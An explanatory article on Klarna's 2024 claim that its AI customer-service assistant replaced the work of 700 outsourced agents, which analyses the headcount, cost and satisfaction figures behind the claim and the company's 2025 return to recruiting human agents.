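# Klarna's return to human customer service agents and its place in the 2026 reports on companies rehiring after AI job cuts

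## Klarna's employees and its outsourced support agents

Klarna is a Swedish bank and payments company, best known for letting shoppers pay in instalments. In February 2024 it announced that its customer service chatbot, built on OpenAI's models, was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive and co-founder, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting had gone too far and that the company was recruiting human agents, though its use of AI kept growing. In the autumn of 2026 Klarna became a leading example in news reports about companies that ask workers they had replaced with AI to return. How well the example fits depends a good deal on whether those workers were Klarna's own employees or agents who answer its customers while working for another company.

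### What Klarna sells and why its customers write in

Siemiatkowski, Niklas Adalberth and Victor Jacobsson founded the company in Stockholm in 2005. Its main product is a type of credit called "buy now, pay later". In an example from the investment platform Interactive Investor, a shopper buying a $100 jacket pays $25 at the checkout and then three further instalments of $25, one every two weeks. Shoppers who keep to the schedule pay nothing extra, but a missed payment can lead to a late fee. The shop receives its $100 at once, less a fee, and Klarna carries the risk that the shopper never pays the rest.

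Klarna earns most of its revenue from fees it charges shops, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. It also offers longer loans, a payment card and savings accounts. At the end of 2025, Klarna had about 118 million active consumers and 966,000 merchants in 26 countries and processed 3.4 million transactions a day, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

A shopper finishes an ordinary card purchase within seconds, but payments for a jacket bought through Klarna can run for six weeks and involve the shopper, the shop and Klarna. People write in to ask when the next payment is due or whether the last one arrived. Siemiatkowski gave "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" as an example of a common question, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. Others have returned the goods and want to know why Klarna still expects payment, or are waiting for a refund that the shop has yet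 to approve. Some dispute the bill for a parcel that never came, and some suspect fraud because they don't recognize a purchase on their account. Klarna handles about 3.4 million transactions a day, so if one in a hundred led to a message, it would receive 34,000 messages a day.

### How a support request is handled

Suppose the buyer of the jacket has paid two instalments and then sent it back. The third instalment is due on Friday, and the shop has not confirmed the return. A human agent who picks up the buyer's message first checks the customer's identity, because the reply will disclose financial details. The agent then finds the policy on payments during a return and checks the order to see what the customer has paid, whether the customer reported the return, and what the shop has recorded. The agent may then pause Friday's payment and, once the shop confirms the return, refund $50 and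 cancel the $50 still owed. If the shop denies receiving the jacket, looking up the policy will not settle the matter, and the agent may have to pass the case to a colleague with more authority or more time to investigate.

An AI assistant can go through the same steps in software. A customer who writes from inside an app has usually already logged in, which identifies them. A language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, interprets the message to determine what the customer wants. The system fetches the policy and the order record, and the model uses them to write a reply. To pause a payment or refund money, the assistant also needs permission to change the company's records, and the company decides how far that permission goes. If a request goes beyond that limit, or the customer asks for a person, the case is handed to a human agent, which is called an escalation.

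In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, an interview from early 2024, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had a "co-pilot", a program that helped human agents work faster, before it launched the AI assistant. The assistant dealt with customers directly and resolved their problems on its own. At first it could not tell people why Klarna had refused them a service, so they needed a human agent to answer that question. By 2025 it could, the technology newsletter Big Technology reported.

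Klarna has stricter rules for formal complaints. It records each one, classifies it by cause and aims to settle the great majority within seven days. Staff should acknowledge a high-priority complaint within an hour and aim to resolve it within 72 hours. EU customers who remain dissatisfied can go to an ombudsman Klarna appoints, and the company must also tell customers about outside bodies that settle disputes.

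### Who employs the agents

Most of the people who do this work have never been on Klarna's payroll. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company did not employ customer service agents itself and bought the service from large providers: "They're outsourced — they are not employees." On a later podcast, he said of the agents that "they work for customer service companies", Customer Experience Dive reported. Klarna's annual report also describes the outsourced agents as people "who are not part of Klarna's workforce" and lists them under suppliers' workers.

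Siemiatkowski said in the same early 2024 interview that Klarna had needed 3,000 agents on average before the AI assistant and now needed a little more than 2,000. The difference fits the figure of 700 full-time equivalents. A full-time equivalent is the amount of work one full-time person does, so two people who each work half the week count as one. A fall of 700 can therefore come from shorter hours, smaller contracts or unfilled posts as well as from dismissals. In May 2025 he still spoke of "the few thousand human agents" whose work Klarna outsourced, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

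In early 2024 Klarna had roughly 4,000 employees. Before the AI assistant, its outsourced workforce was about three quarters of that size and was not included in the company's employee count. These are round numbers from interviews, but they show the proportions.

Klarna still has a lot of say over how the outsourced agents work. It holds weekly reviews with the contractors' managers and team leads, visits each site at least once a year, checks customer satisfaction scores and working hours, and surveys the agents anonymously. But Klarna does not decide which agents keep their jobs. When it orders less work, the contractor can move agents to another client, let them go, or wait until enough of them leave.

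Siemiatkowski said on the podcast that the first of these happened, and that the agents "just shifted" to other work and "nobody lost their job". That may be right, since large contractors serve many clients and staff turnover in call centres is high. But the contractors would hold the records that could prove it, and Siemiatkowski offered no figures from them. It is safer to say that Klarna dismissed none of its own employees when the AI assistant took over this work. Klarna's account doesn't show what became of the individual agents.

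### Why Klarna's own staff shrank

Klarna began cutting employees for financial reasons, before its AI assistant existed. Investors valued the company at $45.6 billion in 2021 but only $6.7 billion in a 2022 funding round, a fall of 85%. Daly (2024) attributed the fall to a rout in technology stocks, set off by the war in Ukraine, and to a sharp rise in interest rates. Interest rates matter more to Klarna than to most technology companies because it pays shops at once, collects from shoppers later, and funds the gap with deposits and borrowing. Even in 2025, when rates had come down, interest made up 19% of its operating expenses.

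In May 2022 Klarna announced that it would lay off about 10% of its staff, roughly 700 people. Siemiatkowski later put the number at around 800, gave the change in investor sentiment as the reason, and told CBS News that none of those people were customer service agents. These employee layoffs are unrelated to the 700 full-time equivalents of outsourced work that the AI assistant took over in 2024. Siemiatkowski was already complaining in early 2024 that people had "conflated" the two events.

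Klarna stopped hiring in October 2023 and then relied on attrition, not replacing employees who chose to leave. By December 2024 headcount had fallen 22% in a year, to about 3,500, mostly through attrition, according to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). Siemiatkowski said he had won over the remaining staff by promising them part of the savings as faster pay rises.

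The table compares Klarna's year-end employee counts with the number of its 5,527 employees of 2022 who would have remained if a fifth of those left had departed each year and Klarna had hired nobody. The counts for 2022 to 2024 come from the company's share-listing filing of March 2025, which Banking Dive reported, and the count for 2025 comes from the annual report.

| End of year | Klarna's employees | Change over the year | 5,527 people at 20% attrition |
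|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | | 5,527 |
| 2023 | 4,352 | −21% | 4,422 |
| 2024 | 3,422 | −21% | 3,537 |
| 2025 | 2,795 | −18% | 2,830 |

The two columns of headcounts never differ by more than about 3.5%. With 20% attrition a year and no hiring, the number of people left after *t* years is 5,527 × 0.8^*t*. This reaches 2,907 after log(2,907/5,527) / log(0.8), or about 2.9 years. Klarna fell below that level during 2025, within three years of the end of 2022. Attrition alone could therefore account for a fall of this size, without any layoffs.

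Siemiatkowski gave the 20% rate in the May 2025 interview, and the annual report supports it. In 2025, 740 employees left Klarna, 22% of those there at the start of the year. That total does not separate resignations from dismissals, so attrition in the strict sense may have been somewhat lower. The figures also show that the freeze had ended. Staff numbers fell by about 600 while 740 people left, so Klarna must have hired between 110 and 170 people during the year. (This is a range because the report gives two slightly different counts for the start of 2025, 3,422 and 3,367.) Few of the recruits can have been young, since the number of employees aged 30 or under fell from 775 to 474, a drop of 39%, against 18% for the whole staff. That is roughly what one would expect of a company that has largely stopped recruiting and whose existing staff are getting older.

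Normal attrition explains the 2023 decline less well than the table suggests. Klarna's headcount fell by 21% that year, although the company stopped hiring only in October. Either Klarna had been recruiting very little well before the formal freeze, or more than the usual fifth of its employees left. The year-end counts are not enough to tell which.

The 2022 layoffs explain almost none of the decline in the table, because Klarna announced them in May and the table starts in December. At most, some people still serving out their notice at the end of the year would count towards the 2023 decline. The layoffs matter only in a comparison that starts earlier. Siemiatkowski has spoken of a peak of 7,000 employees. The 700 to 800 layoffs account for about half of the initial fall from 7,000 to 5,527, and between a sixth and a fifth of the full fall of about 4,200, from 7,000 to 2,795.

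The starting point also affects how much of the decline AI can explain. Customer Experience Dive attributes the whole fall from 7,000 to 3,000 employees to Klarna's use of AI, but AI cannot account for the first 1,500 or so, who had left by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was a month old. Another 1,175 left during 2023, before Klarna announced its AI assistant. The assistant could not have directly lowered the employee count anyway, because the agents whose work it took over were never included in it.

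AI may still have played a large part in the decline by making it possible for Klarna not to replace people who left. Klarna gave this explanation in its filing, where it attributed the reduction to a strategic decision to cut headcount and to gain efficiency "by leveraging AI in our business". Klarna (2026) told investors that revenue had grown by 104% since the last quarter of 2022 while headcount fell by 49%.

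Klarna also reduced its headcount in other ways. It outsourced more of its operations in the lean years, as The Star reported, and sold Klarna Checkout in 2024. Siemiatkowski said in May 2025 that AI was not the only reason for the smaller headcount, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*. The headcounts don't measure how many of the departing employees Klarna would have replaced if it had had no AI.

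Klarna had 2,795 employees in December 2025, the latest count in its annual accounts. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski expected attrition to reduce the staff from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, according to The Star. In August 2024, he had talked about moving toward 2,000 but gave no deadline, Fortune (2024) reported. He has since said that he expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030.

Other published figures count different groups of people. Klarna had 354 consultants at the end of 2025, whom it lists separately from its employees. Including them brings the total to 3,149. Neither number includes the outsourced agents.

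### The share listing

Through most of this period Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had lost $244 million in 2023 and made a profit of $21 million in 2024. It submitted a confidential draft to the American regulator in November 2024, published its filing in March 2025, and paused the plan in April. The sale took place in New York on 10 September 2025, at $40 a share. Klarna raised only $169 million after costs, from five million new shares. Existing shareholders sold more than 29 million of theirs, so they had more to gain from a high price than the company did.

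The newsletter Fintech Takes observed that Klarna had built much of its pitch to investors around its ability to cut operating costs, particularly in customer service and marketing. The announcement about the 700 agents and the interviews about the hiring freeze date from the months before and during these preparations, when Klarna had good reason to make its savings from AI sound large. The figures may still be true, but this is a reason to weigh each one by its source. The employee counts for 2022 to 2025 come from formal filings and annual accounts, for which Klarna is legally responsible, while the number of outsourced agents and the account of what happened to them come from the chief executive's interviews.

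Klarna has remained under pressure to control costs since its stock market listing. By March 2026 it had lost almost two thirds of its market value since September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Klarna's Post-IPO Lockup Period Expires for Early Investors* (2026). In November 2026 the company announced quarterly revenue of $1.01 billion and a smaller loss than before, but missed analysts' profit expectations, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026).

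## The 2024 claim that an AI assistant did the work of 700 agents

Klarna (2024) published its AI assistant's first results in a press release on 27 February 2024, a month after the assistant's worldwide launch. It reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and had their problems solved in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024.

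Klarna took all these measurements itself and named no outsider who had checked them. The customer story *Klarna* on OpenAI's website lists the same figures in the same words. It is not independent confirmation, because OpenAI was selling the models behind the assistant and one of its executives praised Klarna in the press release.

### What the figures measured

The 2.3 million figure covers chats but not phone calls or emails. Klarna did not define a conversation or say whether the total included chats that the assistant began and a human agent finished. "Two thirds" could therefore mean the share of chats the assistant started or the share it resolved. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that owned shares in both Klarna and OpenAI, interviewed Siemiatkowski in a 2024 podcast, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work of...*. He said about 30% of customers did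 not use the assistant, most often because the first thing they typed was "Agent". Those customers seem to fall outside the two thirds, but it is less clear where Klarna counted people who tried the assistant for a while and then asked for a person.

Klarna compared customer satisfaction scores for the assistant and human agents, but it published neither score and did not state how many customers had responded. The customers in the two groups probably also had different problems. People with simple questions are easier to please, and many of those who distrusted chatbots had already opted out. Equal scores therefore do not show that the assistant would have done as well with the human agents' cases.

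During early trials, a bug left customers in a few thousand conversations unaware that they were talking to an AI, which gave Klarna something close to a fairer test. Siemiatkowski said on the podcast that Klarna read the transcripts and concluded that the AI was doing "a heck of a good job". Prejudice against chatbots could not affect how these customers behaved, but Klarna's own staff still judged the transcripts.

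The 25% drop in repeat inquiries is a relative figure. It could mean that the number of customers who wrote in again about the same problem fell from 20 in every 100 to 15, or from 4 to 3. Klarna gave neither the starting rate nor the period within which a second message counted as a repeat. The assistant had been running for only a month, so that period cannot have been long, and a customer who expects a refund in five weeks has no reason to complain yet. Klarna attributed the drop to more accurate answers, but the rate would also fall if more of the cases were easy or if customers gave up.

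The 2 and 11 minutes measure how long customers took to get a problem solved. Siemiatkowski explained on the podcast that human agents often have several chats open, so each customer waits between replies, while the assistant responds instantly, which he called its biggest advantage. He also put the human average at about 14 minutes and did not explain why it differed from the 11 in the press release. These figures don't measure how long an agent works on each case, which is needed to convert the number of chats into a number of jobs.

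### The arithmetic behind the 700

Klarna did not publish how it calculated the figure of 700. When the magazine Fast Company asked for the method, Klarna answered that the figure had nothing to do with its 2022 layoffs (Chakravarti, 2024, *Klarna says its AI assistant has successfully replaced 700 people*). There is no obvious way to calculate 700 from the other figures in the press release.

An agent on a 40-hour week works 160 hours in four weeks, so 700 agents supply 112,000 hours, or 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. At 11 minutes each, the same conversations would have needed about 2,600 agents, most of the 3,000 that Klarna used on average before the assistant.

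The split between the assistant and the human agents is just as puzzling. If the assistant's 2.3 million conversations were two thirds of the total, people handled the remaining 1.15 million of 3.45 million. Subtracting 700 from 3,000 leaves 2,300 agents to handle those. The table shows the workloads, assuming that agents only handle chats and that the number of chats was the same before the launch.

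| | Chats a month | Full-time agents | Chats per agent | Working minutes per chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chats, before the AI assistant | 3.45 million | 3,000 | 1,150 | 8.3 |
| Chats the AI assistant took over | 2.3 million | 700 | about 3,300 | 2.9 |
| Chats left to human agents | 1.15 million | 2,300 | 500 | 19.2 |

On this reckoning, the assistant handled 67% of the chats but did only 23% of the work. This must be partly because it got the easier cases. An agent needs only a minute or two to tell a customer whether a payment has arrived. A dispute over a missing parcel takes far longer, and Siemiatkowski compared Klarna's role in one to "a small mini court" that collects evidence from the shopper and the shop in many emails.

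Handling several chats at once would also explain the 2.9 minutes, since an agent with four chats open can spend less than three minutes of work on a chat that lasts 11. But it makes the 19 minutes harder to explain. Even if the human agents took their 1.15 million chats one at a time, at 11 minutes each, about 1,300 people could handle them all. Either the remaining chats ran much longer than the old average, or the 2,300 agents spent much of their time on other things, probably phone calls and emails. Some of every shift also goes on waiting for the next customer.

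A simpler explanation may be that a conversation is a smaller unit than a case. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the assistant was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, equivalent to the work of about 800 people. That is 1,625 errands per person, about half the number of conversations per "equivalent" agent in 2024. At the same rate, 700 people would have handled 1.14 million errands in the first month, so each errand would have involved about two conversations on average. An agent would then have had 5.9 minutes for each errand, which fits an 11-minute chat if agents usually have two open. This is a guess, since Klarna has not confirmed that it switched units, but it would explain much of the discrepancy.

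Some of the conversations may also have been new, because people ask more questions when they get an instant answer. In 2023 Klarna reported that AI was saving 19 seconds per customer interaction and more than 60,000 hours a year, according to City AM's *Klarna closes losses and touches monthly profit as cost-cutting drive bears fruit*. Those figures imply about 11 million interactions a year, or under a million a month, compared with 3.45 million chats a month in early 2024. The earlier figure may cover only the interactions in which agents used AI, so the comparison doesn't establish that demand more than tripled. But if even part of the increase was real, the assistant was handling many conversations that human agents would not have had.

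The figure of 700 does not look inflated, since Klarna could have claimed a much larger number based on chats and minutes alone. It may have calculated the figure another way. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna needed "the equivalent of 700 fewer full-time agents" than it usually used, which sounds like an estimate of how much less work it would order from its contractors. That would be a sensible measure, though after a single month it was partly a forecast.

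Gergely Orosz, a software engineer who writes a technology newsletter, read the claim differently in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024). He took it to mean that the assistant did the work of 700 agents at any given moment. Covering a full day in eight-hour shifts takes three people per seat, so he calculated that 2,100 jobs were at risk, about two thirds of Klarna's 3,000. That fraction matches the share of chats the assistant handled, but the estimate conflicts with Siemiatkowski's statement that Klarna still needed a little more than 2,000 agents. Three people per seat is also too few for a service that never closes, because covering a 168-hour week with people who work 40 hours each takes 4.2 people per seat. At that rate, 700 seats would take 2,940 people, nearly all of the outsourced workforce.

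### The $40 million

The $40 million works out to about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. This is Klarna's saving from buying less from a contractor, not an agent's salary, because the contractor's price also has to cover supervisors, offices and profit. Orosz divided the $40 million by 2,100 agents instead and got $19,000. The $57,000 figure fits Klarna's accounts reasonably well. At that rate, 3,000 agents would cost $171 million a year, and Klarna spent $240 million on customer service and operations in 2023, according to Fintech Takes.

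Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. The saving was therefore measured against a budget, and a growing company usually budgets for more than it spent the year before. The press release called the sum a profit improvement, but Siemiatkowski did not mention subtracting the cost of building and running the assistant.

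The forecast was about right, by Klarna's own account. In its March 2025 IPO filing, the company put the past year's saving at more than $39 million, according to American Banker's *Klarna files for long-awaited U.S. IPO*. But Fintech Takes noted that customer service and operations costs had fallen by $47 million in 2023, before the AI assistant launched, and by only $37 million in 2024. Klarna was evidently already cutting these costs by other means, and it may have continued to do so after the launch.

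### The fall in call-centre shares

The day after the announcement, shares in the French call-centre company Teleperformance fell by as much as 29.3%, to their lowest price since December 2016. By mid-afternoon the loss had narrowed to 19%, Masoni, Hamel and Turpin (2024) reported for Reuters. Two traders and an analyst linked the fall to Klarna's press release. Concentrix, a large American competitor, lost 11% that day, according to *Klarna, AI and the Teleperformance share price. A festival of fake news* (2024), an article in the call-centre trade magazine En-Contact. *Teleperformance Shares Plunge to a 7-Year-Low Amidst AI Fears* (Fisher, 2024) reported that Teleperformance's shares were still down 16.5% the following Monday.

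Klarna was one of Teleperformance's clients, according to Le Monde, but the lost work alone could hardly justify such a fall. Klarna's contractors together had over 650,000 employees, and 700 is about 0.1% of that. Investors presumably feared that other clients would follow Klarna. They already had some reason to be nervous. In 2023 Teleperformance had announced that it would automate 20% to 30% of its activities within three years, then lowered expectations because clients showed little interest. Its management responded to the February 2024 fall by saying that current business did not support such negative conclusions and that its services already used AI.

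The share price is evidence of how seriously investors took the announcement, but it doesn't support the figure of 700 agents, because traders had the same press release as everyone else.

### Outside tests of the AI assistant

Orosz bought an item through Klarna and questioned the assistant about it. Answers always came within 20 seconds. The assistant seemed to find the relevant passages in Klarna's help documents, repeat or summarise them, and add details of his order such as the shop, the price and the date. He also tried it in Hungarian, his native language, and found its grammar as good as a human speaker's. In 15 minutes of probing, he could not get it to make up an answer, as language models often did at the time.

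He was less impressed by its range. He called the assistant "underwhelming" on X and wrote that it "acts basically as a filter to get to customer support", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago*. Whenever he asked about something outside the documents, it passed him to a human agent. He concluded that the assistant could replace most first-level support, where agents answer routine questions, and that companies had been automating this work for years. An engineer who had worked at Citibank told him that a team there automated 95% of phone requests over two years, around 2008, and closed a call centre of 7,000 people.

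En-Contact also tried the service and quickly reached people. Its phone call to Klarna reached a human agent after a wait of several minutes, and in the app the assistant referred the magazine's staff to an "expert" at the slightest difficulty. These experts were human and rather impatient. One mentioned a system that helped him write his messages but sometimes malfunctioned. The magazine went too far in concluding that Klarna's only new technology was a version of ChatGPT for employees, since Orosz had chatted with a customer-facing assistant days earlier.

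These tests are compatible with Klarna's claim that its assistant handled two thirds of chats. Journalists trying to make a chatbot fail ask unusual questions, while many customers only want to know when their next payment is due. An assistant that answers those customers and passes everyone else to a human could handle most of the chats. The tests do support the explanation that the assistant took the easy chats. That would leave human agents with fewer, harder cases, and their average time per case would rise.

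Two later tests came from companies that sell related products. For *Testing Klarna's Chatbot with a Web Agent*, Yao simulated 20 conversations using testing software from his own company, Arklex. He found that the assistant handled policy questions competently and improved its answers when a user pushed back, but tended to overstate things in short exchanges. Voiceflow's *Behind the hype* described six problems, including plainly wrong answers, and gave advice on building a better support agent, which is Voiceflow's business. Neither test was large enough to measure how often the assistant makes mistakes, and none of the testers had access to Klarna's records of solved and unsolved cases.

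### Klarna's answer about the 2022 layoffs

Many readers remembered that Klarna had laid off about 700 people in 2022 and asked whether the AI assistant had replaced them. Klarna immediately denied it. Its communications lead, Filippa Bolz, said the assistant was "in no way connected" to those layoffs and that the company had made no cuts because of it, according to Gizmodo's *Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People*. She added that four or five large contractors supplied Klarna's agents and moved them to other clients when it needed less support. Siemiatkowski had made the same point on X, though he put the contractors' combined staff at 200,000, while Bolz put it at over 650,000.

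The denial is accurate for the layoffs, which included no customer service agents, but Gizmodo noted that it was not yet clear what would happen to jobs at the contractors.

The distinction between outsourced agents and employees soon blurred. A day after the announcement, Chakravarti's headline described the assistant as replacing "700 people". When Klarna reported its half-year results in August 2024, it discussed the assistant and its falling headcount together. Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024) then described the assistant as doing the work of "700 employees" and reported a fall from about 5,000 positions to 3,800. Those figures covered Klarna's own positions and excluded the contractors'.

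### Siemiatkowski's claims about AI and jobs

In his post on X, Siemiatkowski wrote that society needed to consider what would happen to the people affected as more companies adopted AI. He told CBS News that he wanted policymakers to understand that the change was already happening, and he said on the Sequoia podcast that politicians were too slow to think about it. He suggested that governments support the people the technology displaced, since a 55-year-old translator could not easily start again as "a YouTube influencer", but he did not want to stop the technology itself.

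On the same podcast, he said there was "no chance" that Klarna's human customer service agents would disappear soon, because some customers would always prefer them and the assistant did not yet resolve many complex queries well. He still expected the assistant to handle a growing share of the work as customers learned to trust it.

Siemiatkowski made a much broader claim in a Bloomberg Television interview in New York on 12 December 2024. He said that in his opinion AI could already do "all of the jobs that we, as humans, do", and that it was only a question of how people applied it. Fortune reported the interview the same day, including his remark that employees were "rallying" to use AI. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, dated the claim about jobs to February 2025, probably because Burleigh (2025), in *Klarna’s CEO warns AI is already capable of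 doing any human job*, had quoted both remarks on 3 February without dating the interview. The February date cannot be right, because Siemiatkowski was already writing on X on 6 January about the stir his statement had caused.

In those January posts, he wrote that work, including his own, was "simply reasoning combined with knowledge/experience", and that he believed AI had essentially achieved reasoning, according to Lake (2025), in *Klarna CEO says he feels ‘gloomy’ because AI is developing so quickly*. He felt gloomy about becoming unnecessary but preferred to be honest about it. He also wrote that AI needed further research and development before it could replace jobs, as Shibu (2025) reported in *‘Not Necessarily Super Excited About This’*. That condition makes his claim one about what the technology would make possible, which is much weaker than the sentence newspapers quoted. Akash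 Nigam, who runs the avatar company Genies, told Lake that the idea was still "more speculative than realistic".

Siemiatkowski also had an AI-generated version of himself present Klarna's results for the third quarter of 2024, to make the point that even a chief executive's job was not safe. He told Bloomberg that lawyers, chief executives and bankers had the jobs people liked least, and that because he was two of the three, he had decided, "Let's replace our jobs first." The video showed that software could imitate his face and voice while reading out results, but presenting results is only a small part of running a bank.

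He conceded in May 2025 that he tended to expect things to happen too soon. He told Big Technology that people could put him in "the Elon Musk box" of those who promise something in three months when it will probably take three years.

### Whether the claims served the share listing

Critics suspected another motive for Klarna's openness. En-Contact called the February 2024 announcement "a well-executed communications operation" ahead of a stock market flotation. The timing fits, since Bloomberg had reported that Klarna was talking to American banks about listing as early as the third quarter of 2024, at a valuation of $20 billion, three times what investors had paid in 2022 (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*). That February, however, Siemiatkowski said a listing was probably a few years away. Xataka On's *This Is Klarna’s Sebastian Siemiatkowski* later reported doubts about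 whether he believed his claims or was using them to draw interest to the company. It also quoted the Financial Times's view that AI savings were likely to be a key selling point.

As chief executive, Siemiatkowski may have wanted both to warn the public and to impress investors. In his favour, Klarna could have advertised shorter waiting times without mentioning jobs. Customer Experience Dive reported that he later acknowledged the number 700 had drawn a good deal of anger. But policymakers who wanted to prepare for the change would have needed to know how Klarna arrived at 700, which kinds of cases the assistant resolved, and what the contractors did with the agents. Klarna published none of this with the announcement, though it did give investors a profit forecast.

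## The May 2025 decision to recruit human agents

On 8 May 2025, just over fourteen months after Klarna published the AI assistant's first results, Bloomberg ran an interview with Siemiatkowski. He said that cost-cutting had gone too far and that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. The company was testing "an Uber type of setup", in which agents log in and work remotely, and two had started so far. He hoped these agents would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents, according to The Star's reprint.

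Bloomberg seems to have narrowed its opening sentence during the day. In the version The Star reprinted, Siemiatkowski thought his cost-cutting in general had gone too far, but in Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), he thought this only about cost-cutting "in customer service". The narrower wording fits the interview better, since he expressed no regret about Klarna's shrinking staff. He expected attrition to continue and thought it "very likely within 12 months" that better technology would speed up the decline. Bloomberg's headline about slower job cuts is therefore misleading.

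### The pilot

Klarna had been moving in this direction for some months. In February 2025 Siemiatkowski wrote on X that "in a world of AI nothing will be as valuable as humans" (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*). The advert for the new role, Klarna's *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant* (2025), dates from 13 March, eight weeks before the interview.

Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that he wanted to attract students, people in rural areas and passionate Klarna users. The advert was more selective. Klarna asked for native Swedish speakers who lived in Sweden and used Klarna. Applicants also needed experience in customer service or in a field such as finance, or had to be in at least the second year of a degree in a subject like law or economics. Recruits would answer technical and financial questions by phone, chat and email, look for recurring problems and suggest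 improvements to Klarna's products. They would also help refine its AI tools for customer service.

Ivanova reported that pay started at 400 Swedish kronor, about $41, but did not say what period this covered. In the advert, Klarna offered 400 kronor an hour, plus bonuses that could raise the total to 1,000, but did not explain how agents would earn the bonuses.

An agent who worked 40 hours a week for 46 weeks at the basic rate would make about $76,000 a year. Based on Klarna's 2024 forecast, an outsourced agent cost it only about $57,000, including the contractor's overheads. The comparison is loose because many outsourced agents probably worked in countries with lower wages than Sweden, but it still counts against Fisher's suggestion that Klarna's motive was partly financial. At these rates, Klarna would save money only if the new agents solved cases much faster or worked mainly at busy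 times, even though companies can often do work more cheaply themselves than through a contractor.

The pilot also covered only one language, while the AI assistant could communicate in 35. To replace a few thousand outsourced agents, Klarna would have had to repeat the pilot in many of its other markets, and Siemiatkowski gave no timetable for that.

### What "lower quality" referred to

In the most quoted part of the interview, Siemiatkowski said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor when organising this", and "what you end up having is lower quality". He did not name the AI assistant, so it is unclear whether "this" meant the assistant or customer support as a whole, including the people who worked for contractors.

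Many reporters assumed that he meant the AI. Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All-In on AI* described the assistant as doing the work of "700 really bad agents". It cited surveys in which most people preferred humans to chatbots, but those surveys are not evidence about the answers Klarna's assistant gave. Payment Expert's *Klarna questioned on use of AI to cut down workforce* (2025) reported that Klarna had acknowledged a decline in quality after moving to "AI-only customer service". Klarna never made that move; heise's *After AI offensive* pointed out that several thousand people at contractors were still serving its customers.

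The rest of the interview suggests that Siemiatkowski was at least as unhappy with the outsourced support as with the assistant. Immediately after the remark about lower quality, he said that the future lay in "really investing in the quality of the human support". He planned to replace the outsourced agents rather than take cases away from the assistant, which would have been the obvious remedy if the assistant had been the main problem.

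He was more explicit over the next two weeks, telling Big Technology that Klarna was hiring people for higher-end conversations it had previously outsourced. He also said outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates", according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

By then Klarna had received a week of bad headlines while preparing to sell shares, and criticising its contractors suited it better than criticising its AI. But the advert, which Klarna published well before the headlines, supports his explanation. Klarna asked for people who knew its products from using them and would "confidently challenge the status quo", which is close to the opposite of an agent who follows a template.

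This doesn't rule out the AI assistant as part of the problem. In September 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had "over indexed a little bit" and had spent the previous six months trying to correct course, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). Reuters understood him to mean that Klarna had used AI to cut costs at the expense of improving its service and products. Six months earlier was March, the month of the advert, so he was probably talking about the same change.

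Poor outsourced support and heavy use of AI could also have made each other worse. The assistant left the harder cases to people, and a rigid template is least useful in those, so Klarna would have needed better-trained agents than before. But Siemiatkowski said it had been choosing agents largely on cost.

Klarna's published figures are hard to reconcile with a fall in quality. On 19 May, eleven days after the interview, the company told investors that customer satisfaction had remained steady since the assistant's launch. It also claimed "consistently high quality" at a fraction of the previous cost, Customer Experience Dive reported. The cost of customer service per transaction fell 40%, from $0.32 in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 two years later, though that period began almost a year before the assistant launched.

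Fisher had already noticed the conflict with Klarna's earlier satisfaction figures, and suggested that the scores might have slipped since or that other measures had suffered. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thought satisfaction had held up because the AI was answering the easy requests. Another possible explanation is that Klarna judged the assistant against its human agents, nearly all of them outsourced. If those agents gave mediocre service, the assistant could match their scores and still be mediocre.

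The figures may also have been out of date. Clare Nordstrom, a Klarna spokesperson, told Customer Experience Dive in May 2025 that response times had improved by 82% since the launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Both numbers match the February 2024 press release, since a drop from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%. Either the assistant's performance had barely changed in over a year, or Klarna was still quoting results from the assistant's first month.

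### The clarifications of May and June 2025

Klarna began to correct the coverage within a day. On 9 May a spokesperson told Fortune that "we're very much still AI-first" and that the company was still not replacing employees who left, Ivanova reported. The only exception was recruiting freelance customer service agents.

A week later Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the headlines about a retreat from AI were wrong. He said Klarna was giving AI more customer service work and the assistant was "eating up into level-two support", meaning the harder cases that first-line agents pass on. He expected it to take over still more human work.

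In remarks that March reported on 20 May, he said AI often handled basic tasks, such as checking whether a payment had arrived, more efficiently than people did, but customers with complex problems tended to be happier with a skilled agent. He also conceded that Klarna was "not necessarily the best company in the world" at automated phone menus and FAQ pages. March concluded that the assistant's early results were perhaps less impressive than they had seemed, because other companies had already dealt with many simple questions by other means.

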